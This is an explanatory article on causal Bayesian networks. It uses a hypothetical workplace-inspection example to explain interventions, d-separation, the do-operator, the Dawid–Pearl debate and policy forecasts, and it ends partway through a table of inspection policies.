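# Causal Bayesian networks: simulating policies and explaining the results

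## Bayesian networks, interventions and a worked example

A Bayesian network is a compact way to represent the probability of every combination of values that a set of uncertain variables can take. It consists of a diagram, in which arrows join the variables, and a table of probabilities for each variable. In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows run from causes to their effects, so an analyst can use the network to work out what would probably happen if somebody intervened to change one of the variables.

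Bayesian networks are often used without a causal reading. In *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2014) counts medical diagnosis, fault-finding in machines, genetic counselling and speech recognition among their uses. Most of these tasks involve deciding what to believe from evidence. Choosing a policy requires stronger assumptions because it involves predicting the result of an action.

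### A graph and its tables

A hypothetical safety inspectorate records four variables for each workplace every year. R is the site's risk, high (as in a foundry) or low (as in an office). I is 1 if inspectors visited the site and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the site adopted safety measures, and A is 1 if it had an accident that year.

Four arrows join these variables. We draw R → I because inspectors prefer dangerous sites, and I → S because a visit pushes some managers to act. We draw S → A and R → A because accidents depend on both the measures and how dangerous the work is to begin with. The result is a directed acyclic graph, or graph for short, in which every arrow has a direction and no route along the arrows leads back to its start. Poverty and sickness cause each other, so arrows between them would form a loop. The textbook section *Probabilistic Causal Models* avoids such loops by dating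 the variables, so that sickness this year causes poverty next year.

The variables with an arrow pointing straight into a given variable are its parents. A has two parents, R and S, while R has none. Each variable gets a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values:

| Variable | Parents | Probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R (risk) | none | high: 0.4 |
| I (inspected) | R | 0.8 at high-risk sites, 0.2 at low-risk sites |
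| S (measures) | I | 0.7 if inspected, 0.3 if not |
| A (accident) | R, S | high risk: 0.20 with measures, 0.40 without; low risk: 0.05 with measures, 0.10 without |

The probability of any complete description of a site is the product of one entry from each table:

P(R, I, S, A) = P(R) × P(I | R) × P(S | I) × P(A | R, S)

The upright bar means "given". So the probability that a site is high-risk, receives an inspection, adopts measures and has an accident all the same is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.0448. For a network of any size the rule is P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | paᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. Applied to 10,000 sites that match the tables exactly, it gives these numbers:

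| Risk | Inspected | Measures | Sites | Accidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high | yes | yes | 2,240 | 448 |
| high | yes | no | 960 | 384 |
| high | no | yes | 240 | 48 |
| high | no | no | 560 | 224 |
| low | yes | yes | 840 | 42 |
| low | yes | no | 360 | 36 |
| low | no | yes | 1,440 | 72 |
| low | no | no | 3,360 | 336 |

Four yes-or-no variables have sixteen combinations, so a full list of their probabilities would take fifteen numbers (the sixteenth follows, since they sum to one). The four small tables hold nine. The saving matters little here, but it grows fast with the number of variables. Thirty such variables have more than a billion combinations, yet 240 numbers are enough if none has more than three parents. Pearl (1986) started from this difficulty in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, and also remarked that people quickly judge how likely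 one complication is in a patient with a given disease, but have great trouble judging a long conjunction of facts. Filling in the small tables requires only the easy kind of judgement. The tables are also always consistent with one another, because any set of tables for a graph without loops defines exactly one probability distribution, provided that the entries sum to one where they should. If an expert instead states the joint probabilities of three variables pair by pair, there is usually no distribution that agrees with all three statements.

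To answer a question, analysts add up the probabilities of the combinations that fit it. With four variables, they can do this by hand. For large networks the task is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so analysts often approximate the answer by random simulation.

### Reading independence from the graph

The tables are small because some arrows are missing. S has I as its only parent, so once we know whether inspectors visited a site, knowing the site's risk does not help predict whether it adopted measures. Statisticians call this conditional independence. X and Y are independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning X does not change the probability of Y.

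Arrows can meet at a variable in three ways, and each has its own consequence for independence.

In a chain such as R → I → S, R and S are associated, but the association disappears when I is held fixed. In the example, 62% of high-risk sites adopt measures and only 38% of low-risk sites do, because inspectors visit high-risk sites more. Among inspected sites, 70% adopt measures whether their risk is high or low.

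In a fork, such as I ← R → A, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. Inspections and accidents are both more frequent at high-risk sites, so they would be correlated even if inspections had no effect on accidents. Comparing only sites of equal risk removes this part of the correlation. R is called a confounder because it is a common cause of the variable that someone wants to change (I) and the outcome (A).

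In the collider R → A ← S, by contrast, the two ends can be independent until one learns the value in the middle, which makes them dependent. Considering only inspected sites blocks the chain through I, and 72.7% of these sites are high-risk, whether or not they adopted measures. Among the inspected sites that had no accident during the year, however, 69.2% of those with measures are high-risk, compared with 64.0% of those without. This is because a site that avoided accidents without measures is more likely to have been low-risk from the start. Learning about an effect of the collider, such as a compensation claim, can also make the two ends dependent.

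The inspected sites that had an accident show no such difference, with 91.4% being high-risk in both groups. The percentages match only because measures happen to halve the accident rate at both kinds of site. *Probabilistic Causal Models* calls such independences unstable because a slight change in the tables destroys them.

The general test is called d-separation. A path between two variables is any route along the arrows, regardless of which way they point. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has nothing downstream of it in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then X and Y are independent given Z, whatever numbers are in the tables.

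In the inspection graph, no arrow joins R and S, and none joins I and A. Two paths connect R and S, one through I and one through A. Conditioning on I blocks the first, and the collider at A blocks the second unless we also condition on A. Two paths also connect I and A, one through S and one through R, so we must condition on both S and R to block them. Anyone with the records can check whether R and S are independent given I, and whether I and A are independent given S and R.

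### How the arrows came to mean causes

Diagrams of this kind began as causal diagrams. The American geneticist Sewall Wright devised path analysis in 1918, and *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) reconstructs how he used it to study coat colour in guinea pigs. Wright wanted to know how much of the variation came from heredity and how much from the environment. He drew arrows to each animal's coat from its genetic make-up, the environment shared by litter-mates and irregularities of development, and gave each arrow a coefficient for its strength. The correlation between two animals then had to equal the total obtained by multiplying the coefficients along each path connecting them and adding the products. Wright used measured correlations and Mendel's laws to get enough equations to solve for the unknowns. In a group that mated at random, heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation and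 irregular development for 57.5%.

Wright based the arrows on what he already knew about inheritance. Correlations alone could not have given him the diagram. His method could estimate the relative importance of the causes he had drawn, and he also proposed it for testing a causal hypothesis. It assumed that effects were linear and additive.

Few statisticians took notice of path analysis. Karl Pearson, who dominated the field, held that causation was just perfect correlation, but Dong thinks there were other reasons for the neglect too: the diagrams were an unfamiliar formalism whose power nobody had yet proved, physics had accustomed people to a different notion of cause, and statisticians did not yet reason from explicit models. Social scientists took up path analysis several decades later.

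Pearl came to graphs differently, in the 1980s, while looking for a computational model of how people combine scraps of evidence into one interpretation. He needed probabilities that a machine could store and update. In *Bayesian Networks* (1985), he defined the arrows as direct causal influences. A year later he also allowed an arrow to represent a mere association, with a direction that might be chosen mainly to make the calculation easier.

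Pearl had a mathematical reason for this. A correct network can be built from any ordering of the variables by choosing each variable's parents from those earlier in the list. Suppose several people toss coins and a detector goes off if any coin lands heads. Listing the coins first gives a graph with one arrow from each coin to the detector, while listing the detector first gives a graph that joins every variable to every other. Both graphs describe the same probabilities. People still tend to draw the same network for the same situation. Pearl attributed this to the order in which causes produce effects, which gives everyone a standard way to list the variables.

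In the 1990s researchers returned to the causal reading and gave it a theory. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines laid down axioms connecting causal graphs with probabilities and proved a theorem about the effects of manipulating a variable. Pearl and his colleague Thomas Verma had treated each variable and its parents as a mechanism that stays the same unless someone alters it. This work had a practical purpose. As Shachter (2013) observed in a paper from the mid-1990s, knowing that smoking and lung cancer go together does not tell people whether taking up smoking will raise their own chance of the disease.

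### Seeing and doing

The example of fire and smoke in Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning* (2019) shows what the causal reading adds to a network. An arrow from fire to smoke, with suitable probability tables, fits the observed frequencies. An arrow from smoke to fire fits them equally well, with tables derived from the first by Bayes' rule. Records of fire and smoke alone, however many, therefore cannot favour either arrow. But putting out the fire stops the smoke, while clearing the smoke does not affect the fire. Choosing the arrow requires knowledge about the world, specifically about which variable responds to the other.

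Pearl's standard illustration has five variables. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Someone who sees the sprinkler on can infer that the season is probably dry and that it has probably not rained, but someone who turns it on can infer neither from doing so. The pavement gets wet in both cases, but the chance that it was already wet differs, so the two cases need different calculations.

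If we see that the sprinkler is on, the probability that the pavement is slippery is an ordinary conditional probability, the proportion of occasions with the sprinkler on when the pavement is slippery. If we turn the sprinkler on ourselves, we find the probability by deleting the arrow from season to sprinkler, setting the sprinkler to "on", and leaving the rest of the network as it was. Pearl writes do(X = x) for such an intervention, which distinguishes P(slippery | sprinkler on) from P(slippery | do(sprinkler on)). The first belongs to the observational distribution, which describes what we see when nobody intervenes, and the second belongs to an interventional distribution.

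The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as overriding the usual causes of one variable without interfering with the processes behind the others. That a real policy does this is an assumption, and sometimes a doubtful one. Experimenters use randomised trials to try to achieve it in practice. When a coin toss determines who takes a drug, factors such as education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it, so the experimenter has in effect removed the arrows into the treatment.

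Observing a variable and intervening on it can even change a prediction in opposite directions. People who take marijuana are more likely to take hard drugs. *Probabilistic Causal Models* gives a graph in which a general proneness to drugs leads to both, but marijuana also has side-effects that reduce the appetite for harder drugs. Under that graph, learning that a person takes marijuana raises the probability that they take hard drugs, while giving them marijuana may lower it. The textbook leaves open whether the graph is reasonable. But the correlation is equally consistent with marijuana being a gateway to hard drugs, so it cannot by itself establish what a ban would do.

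Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, have named the Pearl Causal Hierarchy. For the inspectorate they look like this:

| Level | Activity | Question | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | seeing | How common are accidents at sites that inspectors visited? | P(A=1 \| I=1) |
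| Intervention | doing | How common would accidents be if inspectors visited every site? | P(A=1 \| do(I=1)) |
| Counterfactual | imagining | This site had no visit and had an accident. Would a visit have prevented it? | P(A=0 had I been 1 \| I=0, A=1) |

According to Pearl's note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* (2016), a model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but never those above. Records are enough to answer first-level questions. Second-level questions require either an experiment or records together with a causal graph.

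Even a perfect experiment is not enough to answer third-level questions, because nobody can rerun last year at the same site with the inspection added. Among high-risk sites, for example, 40% have an accident without measures and 20% with them. Perhaps the measures prevent accidents at half of the sites that would have had one and cause none elsewhere. Or perhaps they prevent all of those accidents but cause new ones at sites that would have been fine. Both cases produce the same two percentages. Telling them apart requires equations for how each individual site would respond, which the tables of a causal Bayesian network do not contain. Most policy decisions, however, depend on second-level questions.

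### The inspection puzzle

An official at the inspectorate uses the records on the 10,000 sites to check whether inspections work. Inspectors visited 4,400 sites, and 910 of these (20.7%) had an accident. Of the 5,600 sites they did not visit, 680 (12.1%) had one. The rate over all sites was 15.9%.

The higher accident rate at inspected sites does not show whether inspections help, do harm or have no effect. Inspectors go where the danger is: 72.7% of the sites they visited were high-risk, against 14.3% of the rest. We would therefore expect more accidents at inspected sites even if the visits were useless. This is a reason to distrust the comparison as a case for cutting inspections to save money, but it does not prove that the visits do any good.

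The graph has two paths between inspection and accident. Along I → S → A, a visit changes what the site does about safety, and this is the effect the ministry wants to know. The other path, I ← R → A, exists only because risk both draws inspectors and causes accidents. The gap between 20.7% and 12.1% mixes the two. The ministry's decision depends on the result of an intervention, namely whether paying for inspectors to visit more sites would raise the overall accident rate above 15.9% or lower it.

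## What the arrows and the missing arrows assume

The inspectorate's records cannot determine the direction of every arrow. Suppose we reverse the arrow between risk and inspection, so that it runs from I to R, and recalculate both variables' tables from the same records. The new network reproduces the data on the 10,000 sites exactly and implies the same two conditional independences as the original. But as a causal model, it implies that an inspection makes a workplace dangerous. Inspections and accidents would then have no common cause, and the official's raw figure of 20.7% would be the correct forecast of the accident rate under a policy of inspecting every site.

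We reject that network because of what we know about foundries and inspectors. To predict the result of an intervention from a graph, we have to add assumptions about how the variables would respond.

### Four assumptions

A modeller who draws no arrow from one variable to another assumes that the first has no direct effect on the second. A direct effect is one that doesn't pass through any other variable in the graph, so whether an arrow belongs depends on which other variables the graph includes. If the inspectorate stopped recording S, the modeller would have to draw I → A, because the effect of a visit on A would no longer pass through another variable in the graph.

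In the inspection graph, leaving out R → S assumes that foundries and offices behave the same way as each other, both with and without a visit. That rules out a foundry owner who installs guards because the danger is obvious. Leaving out I → A assumes that visits prevent accidents only through the recorded measures. This assumption fails if workers take more care for a month after a visit, or if the inspector switches off a faulty press on the spot. It also fails if a visited site starts to report injuries it would once have hidden, because I then affects A as recorded, even if the site is no safer.

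Causal sufficiency is the assumption that the graph includes every common cause of any two of its variables. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) quotes a version from the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins that requires including even unmeasured common causes. A cause of only one variable can be left out. For example, bad weather causes accidents, but if it doesn't affect risk, visits or measures, the accident probabilities already account for it. A manager's conscientiousness, however, would be a common cause of S and A if conscientious managers both install guards unprompted and train new workers well. Part of the gap between the 40% accident rate at high-risk sites without measures and the 20% rate with them would then be due to the manager, and forcing the same measures on a careless manager would reduce accidents by less than the tables suggest.

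Modularity is the assumption that an intervention on one variable leaves the probability tables of all the others unchanged. A large policy can easily break this assumption. If the ministry sends inspectors to every site, raising the number of visits from 4,400 to 10,000, modularity requires that 70% of visited sites still adopt measures and that 40% of all sites are still high-risk. But inspectors might rush their visits, and managers might then feel free to ignore them. Firms might also close their foundries to escape attention.

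The graph must also have no feedback loops. The example therefore assumes that an accident does not bring inspectors to the site in the same year, although it probably would in reality, because an arrow A → I would close the loop I → S → A → I. Giving each variable a date removes the loop, as it did for poverty and sickness, but may add variables to the graph. An accident last year might both bring an inspector this year and frighten the manager into adopting measures. It would then be a common cause of I and S, so causal sufficiency would require the modeller to include it.

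### A condition on every intervention

The formal definition gathers these assumptions into one condition. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, start with the interventions and introduce the graph afterwards. Let V be the set of variables, and let P(v | do(X = x)) be the probability that they take the values v when somebody sets the variables in X to x. X may contain one variable, several or none. These distributions form a family. In the inspection example, an intervention can leave each of the four variables alone or set it to either of its two values, so the family has 3⁴ = 81 members, including the observational distribution. The only requirement on the family at this stage is that interventions succeed, so that a variable set to x takes the value x with probability 1.

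A graph is a causal Bayesian network for the family if every member obeys this formula, the truncated factorisation:

P(v | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), multiplying over the variables not in X, if v agrees with x

P(v | do(X = x)) = 0, if v does not agree with x

For a policy of visiting every site, the formula becomes

P(R, S, A | do(I = 1)) = P(R) × P(S | I = 1) × P(A | R, S)

The table for I is gone, and the other three are unchanged. If the definition holds, the nine numbers in the original tables are enough to calculate all 81 distributions.

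By this definition, a graph is causal only in relation to a family of distributions. The altered graph with I → R describes the observational distribution perfectly. It would be causal if visits made sites dangerous, but otherwise it gives the wrong distribution under do(I = 1).

Some constraints hold for every causal Bayesian network, whatever its arrows. For example, P(y | do(x)) is never smaller than P(x, y). Inspectors visited and an accident happened at 910 of the 10,000 sites, so every graph over these variables must give an accident rate of at least 9.1% for a policy of visiting every site.

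### Definitions for building the graph

The truncated factorisation is convenient for calculation but is little help in deciding which arrows to draw. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore set out three local definitions, which break the condition into smaller judgements. All three require the graph's conditional independences to hold under every intervention, but they differ in what else the modeller has to assume.

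The modular definition, which comes from Pearl's earlier work, concerns each variable and its parents:

P(vᵢ | paᵢ, do(X = x)) = P(vᵢ | paᵢ), for every variable Vᵢ outside X

To accept this assumption for the accident table, a modeller must believe that high-risk sites with measures have accidents in 20% of cases, whether they chose the measures or the ministry imposed them, and whether or not anyone ordered a visit. Given the values of a variable's parents, interventions elsewhere must not change its probabilities. This is a natural way to think about one mechanism at a time, but checking it in full is impractical. There are 26 possible interventions on the three variables other than A. With thirty yes-or-no variables, each table would have to hold under about 69 trillion interventions.

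In the missing-link definition, the modeller imagines fixing the parents of Y from outside. If no arrow runs from X to Y, then setting X as well must make no difference to Y, and this must remain true whatever other variables W are also fixed:

P(y | do(x, pa_Y, w)) = P(y | do(pa_Y, w))

For the absent arrow I → A, the modeller must believe that if the ministry could fix both a site's risk and its measures, ordering a visit would not change its chance of an accident. This condition covers only missing arrows, so in a graph containing only S → A, it would let P(A | do(S)) differ from P(A | S) by any amount. The definition therefore also requires that a variable has the same distribution when its parents are set to given values as when they are observed at those values. The conscientious manager would violate this requirement, because sites that choose measures would have fewer accidents than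 sites forced to adopt them.

Bareinboim and colleagues find the missing-link condition more intuitive than modularity because it relies on causal relationships, and they think most scientific knowledge takes that form. Modularity involves conditioning on observations, which can create associations like the one between risk and measures at the collider A. People reason badly about such associations, and a modeller who thinks only about what would happen if the variables were set does not have to allow for them.

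The pairwise definition lets the modeller consider two variables at a time. The modeller imagines varying X while holding every variable except X and Y fixed. If there is no arrow from X to Y, the distribution of Y must stay the same. The inspection graph has twelve ordered pairs of variables and four arrows, so the modeller must consider eight such claims. The definition still requires that setting parents is equivalent to observing them. It also requires that if two variables separately have no direct effect on a third, changing both together has none either. The proof needs this last condition, which usually holds in practice.

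Bareinboim and colleagues proved that a graph satisfying any one of the four definitions satisfies them all. A modeller can therefore build the graph pair by pair and then calculate with the truncated factorisation. Controlled experiments could in principle test each local condition, and if one fails, the network will give a wrong answer for at least some interventions.

### Why a missing arrow is the stronger claim

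An arrow allows a direct effect of any size, including zero, because the rows of a probability table can be identical. Leaving the arrow out assumes that the direct effect is exactly zero. The forum post *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* compares this to leaving a term out of a regression equation.

The missing arrows reduce how many numbers the tables need. With all six arrows running forwards in the order R, I, S, A, the tables would need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 numbers, as many as the full list of probabilities, and could fit any records. Omitting R → S cuts the table for S from four numbers to two, and omitting I → A cuts the table for A from eight to four. These omissions are the only claims in the graph that the inspectorate's records could contradict. Someone who drew all six arrows would still be making causal claims, because each arrow leaves out its reverse, but the records could not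 contradict them.

Including a doubtful arrow is therefore usually safer than omitting it, provided that it runs from an earlier cause to a later effect. An unnecessary arrow of this kind makes the estimates less precise, but the forecast is still right on average. For instance, the model without I → A estimates the accident rate at high-risk sites with measures from 2,480 sites, whereas a model with that arrow would estimate the rate at the uninspected sites among them from only 240. If the modeller wrongly omits an arrow, the forecast may be biased, and collecting more records of the same kind will not remove the bias.

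Time order justifies most of the omissions. If the inspectorate classified sites in January, visited them in spring, recorded their measures in summer and counted accidents in autumn, six of the eight missing arrows would run backwards in time. The other two, R → S and I → A, would run forwards, so the modeller needs a different argument for leaving them out.

One such argument comes from knowledge of the mechanism. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, advises asking where the variation in a variable comes from, and drawing an arrow from each direct source. For S, that means finding out why sites adopt safety measures. If insurers charge a higher premium to foundries without guards, but not to offices without them, R → S belongs in the graph. For A, we can argue that a visit prevents an accident only by changing something at the site. Omitting I → A is then defensible if S covers all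 such changes. If a critic doubts that it does, the best response may be to record more kinds of measure, or to draw the arrow.

Past experiments can also supply evidence. An experiment based on the pairwise definition could take sites whose risk and measures will stay fixed, send inspectors to a random half, and compare accidents. A clear difference would show that the graph should include I → A. Finding no difference would support omitting the arrow only up to the precision of the trial, since no finite experiment can distinguish a zero effect from a tiny one.

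### The dispute between Dawid and Pearl

Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid have long disagreed about what justifies reading arrows as causes. In *Beware of the DAG!* (2010), Dawid argued that inferring independences from observational data and drawing causal conclusions from the resulting directed acyclic graph (DAG) needed more explicit justification than it usually received. He also argued that formal causal language should be kept separate from intuitive causal assumptions.

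In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid calls the underlying mistake reification, which means treating a feature of a representation as a feature of the world. Independence is symmetric, so if learning R does not help to predict S, learning S does not help to predict R. Arrows have a direction, but R → I → S, R ← I ← S and R ← I → S all represent only that R and S are independent given I. Dawid compares the arrows to construction lines in an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but correspond to nothing in the house.

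Declaring that arrows mean "direct causes" does not satisfy him either. To check whether such a graph is correct, we would need to know what a direct cause is without referring to the graph, and he finds the usual notions too woolly for that. He starts instead from what happens when someone intervenes, and gives the intervention a variable of its own. For the inspectorate this would be F_I, with an arrow into I. F_I is "idle" when inspectors choose sites as usual, 1 when the ministry orders a visit and 0 when it forbids one. It has no probabilities, because the ministry picks its value, but we can still ask whether another variable has the same distribution in all three regimes. With F_I added, the inspection graph implies:

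| Independence | What it means for the ministry |
| --- | --- |
| R is independent of F_I | Ordering or forbidding visits does not change how many sites are high-risk |
| S is independent of F_I given I | Managers respond to an ordered visit as they would to a routine one |
| A is independent of F_I given R and S | At sites of the same risk with the same measures, accidents are equally common in every regime |

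These three statements are enough to justify the truncated factorisation for visits. They also distinguish the original graph from the altered one with I → R, where the number of high-risk sites depends on F_I.

Dawid accepts that Pearl's reading of a graph is clear. Under that reading, each variable's table stays the same whether its parents took their values naturally or by intervention. But he objects that readers can't tell from the diagram alone whether its author intended this reading. People can move from a probabilistic graph to a causal one without noticing that they have added an assumption.

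Pearl replied in *Causation and decision* that variables such as F_I cannot themselves supply the causal content. Without S, the example could be drawn with arrows from R to I and A and from I to A, or with all three arrows reversed. Neither graph implies any independence among the three variables, so no records could be evidence for one over the other. Yet adding F_I to the first graph makes risk independent of the ministry's order, while adding it to the second makes accidents independent of that order. To know which is right, the modeller must already have understood the arrows causally. Pearl, who had used such extra variables in the early 1990s and then dropped them, concluded that they are clutter.

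He also based an argument for graphs on how people store causal knowledge. He thinks they remember which variables "listen to" which others, a notion that also covers causes nobody can manipulate, such as the moon's effect on the tides. He wrote that after 37 years of working with Dawid's notation, he still could not be sure that a list of independences had no symbol missing. With a graph, he might doubt whether he knew enough to place each arrow, but never whether the graph represented what he did know, such as that roosters do not cause the sunrise.

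Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, answered that Pearl had mistaken his starting point. He begins with a graph that already includes F_I and expresses his causal assumptions, and would never add F_I to an arbitrary graph that happened to fit the records. He regards Pearl's starting graph as the same kind of graph with the intervention variables hidden. Pearl had remarked that Dawid's assumptions need checking for every decision variable, and Dawid replied that of course they do, as do Pearl's. He found the "listening" metaphor obscure without further explanation. For causes that nobody can manipulate, he suggested looking for relationships that stay the same across settings, such as a clinical test having the same error rates in every hospital.

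The two are close in substance. Neither believes that independences in the records are enough, and both rely on the modeller's judgement that certain probabilities would stay the same. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, brought Dawid's theory closer to a third tradition, which describes causal effects by the outcomes each person would have under different treatments. They reformulated the theory in an essentially equivalent way and showed that it matched the graphs used in that tradition.

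Dawid's version has a practical advantage for assessing policies. With F_I alone, the modeller has to defend claims about only three regimes, whereas Pearl's definition covers all 81 distributions, including those in which somebody sets a site's risk or its accidents directly. A ministry can order visits, but it is hard to say what setting a foundry's risk to "low" would involve. Shpitser (2022), in *Comment on "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"*, also favoured allowing interventions on only some variables, because this is closer to how subject experts think. But he doubted that Dawid's approach gave any reason beyond convenience to use directed acyclic graphs in particular. Pearl's point about memory matters most when experts have to supply the graph, though his evidence for it was largely his own experience.

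### One probability model for two settings

Researchers also disagree about whether causal inference needs special notation. Pearl has maintained that probability theory must be extended with the do-operator. *Causal inference I recommend the classical approach* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, described a causal model as just a predictive model in which the prediction is conditional on applying some treatment. *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) turned this view into an explicit method, in which one ordinary probability model covers both the observed setting and the setting after the intervention.

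In the headache example, severity is a confounder because it raises both the dose of aspirin people take and how long the headache lasts. The recipe gives every variable a counterpart in an imagined second setting, where someone assigns the dose regardless of severity. Severity has the same distribution in both settings, and duration depends on severity and dose in the same way. Data from the first setting can then inform predictions about the second through ordinary probability theory.

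For the inspectorate, with stars marking the second setting, the model of that setting would be

P(R\*, I\*, S\*, A\*) = P(R\*) × Q(I\*) × P(S\* | I\*) × P(A\* | R\*, S\*)

Here Q is the ministry's new rule for visits, and the other three tables come from the old setting. If Q sends inspectors everywhere, this gives the same answer as the truncated factorisation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat the do-operator as useful shorthand, and they do not propose to abandon Pearl's tools. Similarly, they think the word "causal" indicates that the modeller intends to derive interventional distributions from the network, but adds nothing to the mathematics.

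Writing out both settings requires the modeller to state which tables carry over, so the forecast doesn't depend on an unexamined choice of arrow. With the shorthand, choosing between graphs that imply the same independences changes the forecast, as it did when we reversed R → I.

The assumptions remain. Sharing the tables is the same assumption as modularity, and we cannot confirm from the old setting's records that it will hold in the new one. Hidden common causes are also still as much of a problem. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the example of fever, which might both influence how much aspirin people take and indicate a type of headache that responds differently to aspirin. If the model omits fever, the modeller will not get an answer to the question they meant to ask.

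The modeller must also distinguish common causes from variables that carry the effect. Aspirin might work mainly by lowering the body's level of prostaglandins. If the modeller treats that level as a background condition and copies its old distribution into the new setting, the model leaves out the main way the drug works. The time of measurement helps to distinguish the two, because only a variable measured before people chose their dose could have influenced the choice. In the inspectorate's case, safety measures carry the effect of visits. If the modeller copied the existing combinations of risk and measures into the new setting, instead of letting measures respond to visits, the forecast would stay at the present accident rate of 15.9% however many sites the inspectors visited.

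## Calculating what a policy would do

If the inspection graph is right and modularity holds, the nine numbers in its tables are enough to forecast the accident rate under any policy for visits. The simplest policy is to visit every site.

### From modularity to a formula

As long as nobody intervenes, the probability of a complete description of a site is P(R) × P(I | R) × P(S | I) × P(A | R, S). Suppose the ministry orders a visit to every site. By modularity, the factors for R, S and A stay the same. The order overrides the inspectors' preference for dangerous sites, so the factor for I becomes 1 for a visit and 0 for no visit, whatever the site's risk. Descriptions without a visit therefore have probability 0. For the others, the factor is 1 and can be left out, which gives the truncated factorisation, P(R) × P(S | I = 1) × P(A | R, S).

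*Polynomial Constraints in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2012) gives the same argument for setting any number of variables at once. Robins introduced the formula in 1986 as the g-formula. According to *Causal Inference* (2025), Spirtes and colleagues later rediscovered it independently as the manipulation theorem, and Pearl as the truncation formula.

To find the accident rate, we add up the four combinations that include an accident:

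| Risk | Measures | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high | yes | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.20 | 0.056 |
| high | no | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.40 | 0.048 |
| low | yes | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.05 | 0.021 |
| low | no | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.10 | 0.018 |

The total is 0.143, so 14.3% of sites would have an accident if inspectors visited all of them. If they visited none, only 30% of sites would adopt measures, and the same calculation gives an accident rate of 18.7%. Inspecting every site instead of none would lower the accident rate by 4.4 percentage points, or 440 accidents a year among 10,000 sites.

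### Where the official's comparison went wrong

In the records, inspected sites have more accidents than the others (20.7% against 12.1%). Splitting the sites by risk shows why:

| Sites | Accident rate, high-risk | Accident rate, low-risk | Share that are high-risk | Overall accident rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visited, in the records | 26% | 6.5% | 72.7% | 20.7% |
| All, if every site is visited | 26% | 6.5% | 40% | 14.3% |
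| Not visited, in the records | 34% | 8.5% | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| All, if no site is visited | 34% | 8.5% | 40% | 18.7% |

At each level of risk, visited sites have fewer accidents than unvisited ones, and the accident rates in the records are the same as those under the policies. The official made a weighting error, because the raw comparison weights the risk levels differently for visited and unvisited sites. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

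Pearl also writes the truncated factorisation as a division, which corrects the weights directly. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013), a paper from 1994, he divides the observed probability of each description by the probability that the variable being set would have taken its value anyway, given its parents. A high-risk site has a 0.8 chance of a visit, so each visited one counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 sites. A low-risk site has a 0.2 chance, so each visited one counts as 1/0.2 = 5 sites. The records contain 832 accidents at visited high-risk sites and 78 at visited low-risk sites. The estimate for visiting every site is therefore 832 × 1.25 + 78 × 5 = 1,430 accidents, or 14.3% of 10,000.

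The division needs only the parents of the variable that the ministry sets, so the analyst can do without the rest of the graph, as Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning* points out. The forecast of 14.3% would therefore still hold if the graph were missing some arrows. For example, the weighted records would still give the right answer if a visit also made workers more careful, which would add the arrow I → A. They would not if inspectors also chose sites by something unrecorded that affects accidents.

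The formula implies that an intervention can change only the variables downstream of the one being set, so ordering visits leaves the share of high-risk sites at 40%. It also implies that observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value give the same forecast for any outcome that is independent of the variable's parents once its value is known. Risk affects measures only through visits, so the 70% adoption rate among visited sites is also the rate we would expect if visits were ordered.

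This calculation does not check whether the arrows point the right way. Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026) point out in *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* that cutting arrows gives a valid forecast only if the arrows follow the true direction of causation. The full formula also multiplies the tables of all the variables in the graph, so if one of them is unrecorded, the records may not determine the answer. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) states this difficulty in general terms.

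### Rules and lotteries

Visiting 10,000 sites would take more than twice as many visits as inspectors make now. The ministry is more likely to consider a rule, such as visiting only the high-risk sites, or a lottery that gives every site the same chance. For these policies, we replace the table for I instead of deleting it.

Tian (2012), in *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans*, sets out the general method. Let X be the variables that the policy controls, and let cᵢ be the values of whatever information the policy uses to set variable i. Then

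P(v | policy) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ) × ∏ P\*(vᵢ | cᵢ)

where the first product covers the variables outside X and the second those inside it. P\* is a new table that the ministry chooses. For a fixed value, the table has a 1 for that value in every row. For a rule, it has a 1 for whichever value the rule selects in that row, and for a lottery it has probabilities in between. We redraw the graph to match, removing the old arrows into each controlled variable and adding arrows from the information that the policy uses. This information cannot include anything downstream of the variable itself. Inspectors cannot choose their spring visits by looking at accidents in the autumn.

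For the inspectorate, a policy comes down to two numbers, the chance of a visit at a high-risk site and the chance at a low-risk site:

| Policy | Chance of a visit, high-risk | Chance of a visit, low-risk | Sites inspected | Accident rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect no site | 0 | 0 | 0% | 18.7% |
| Lottery over 40% of sites | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% | 16.9% |
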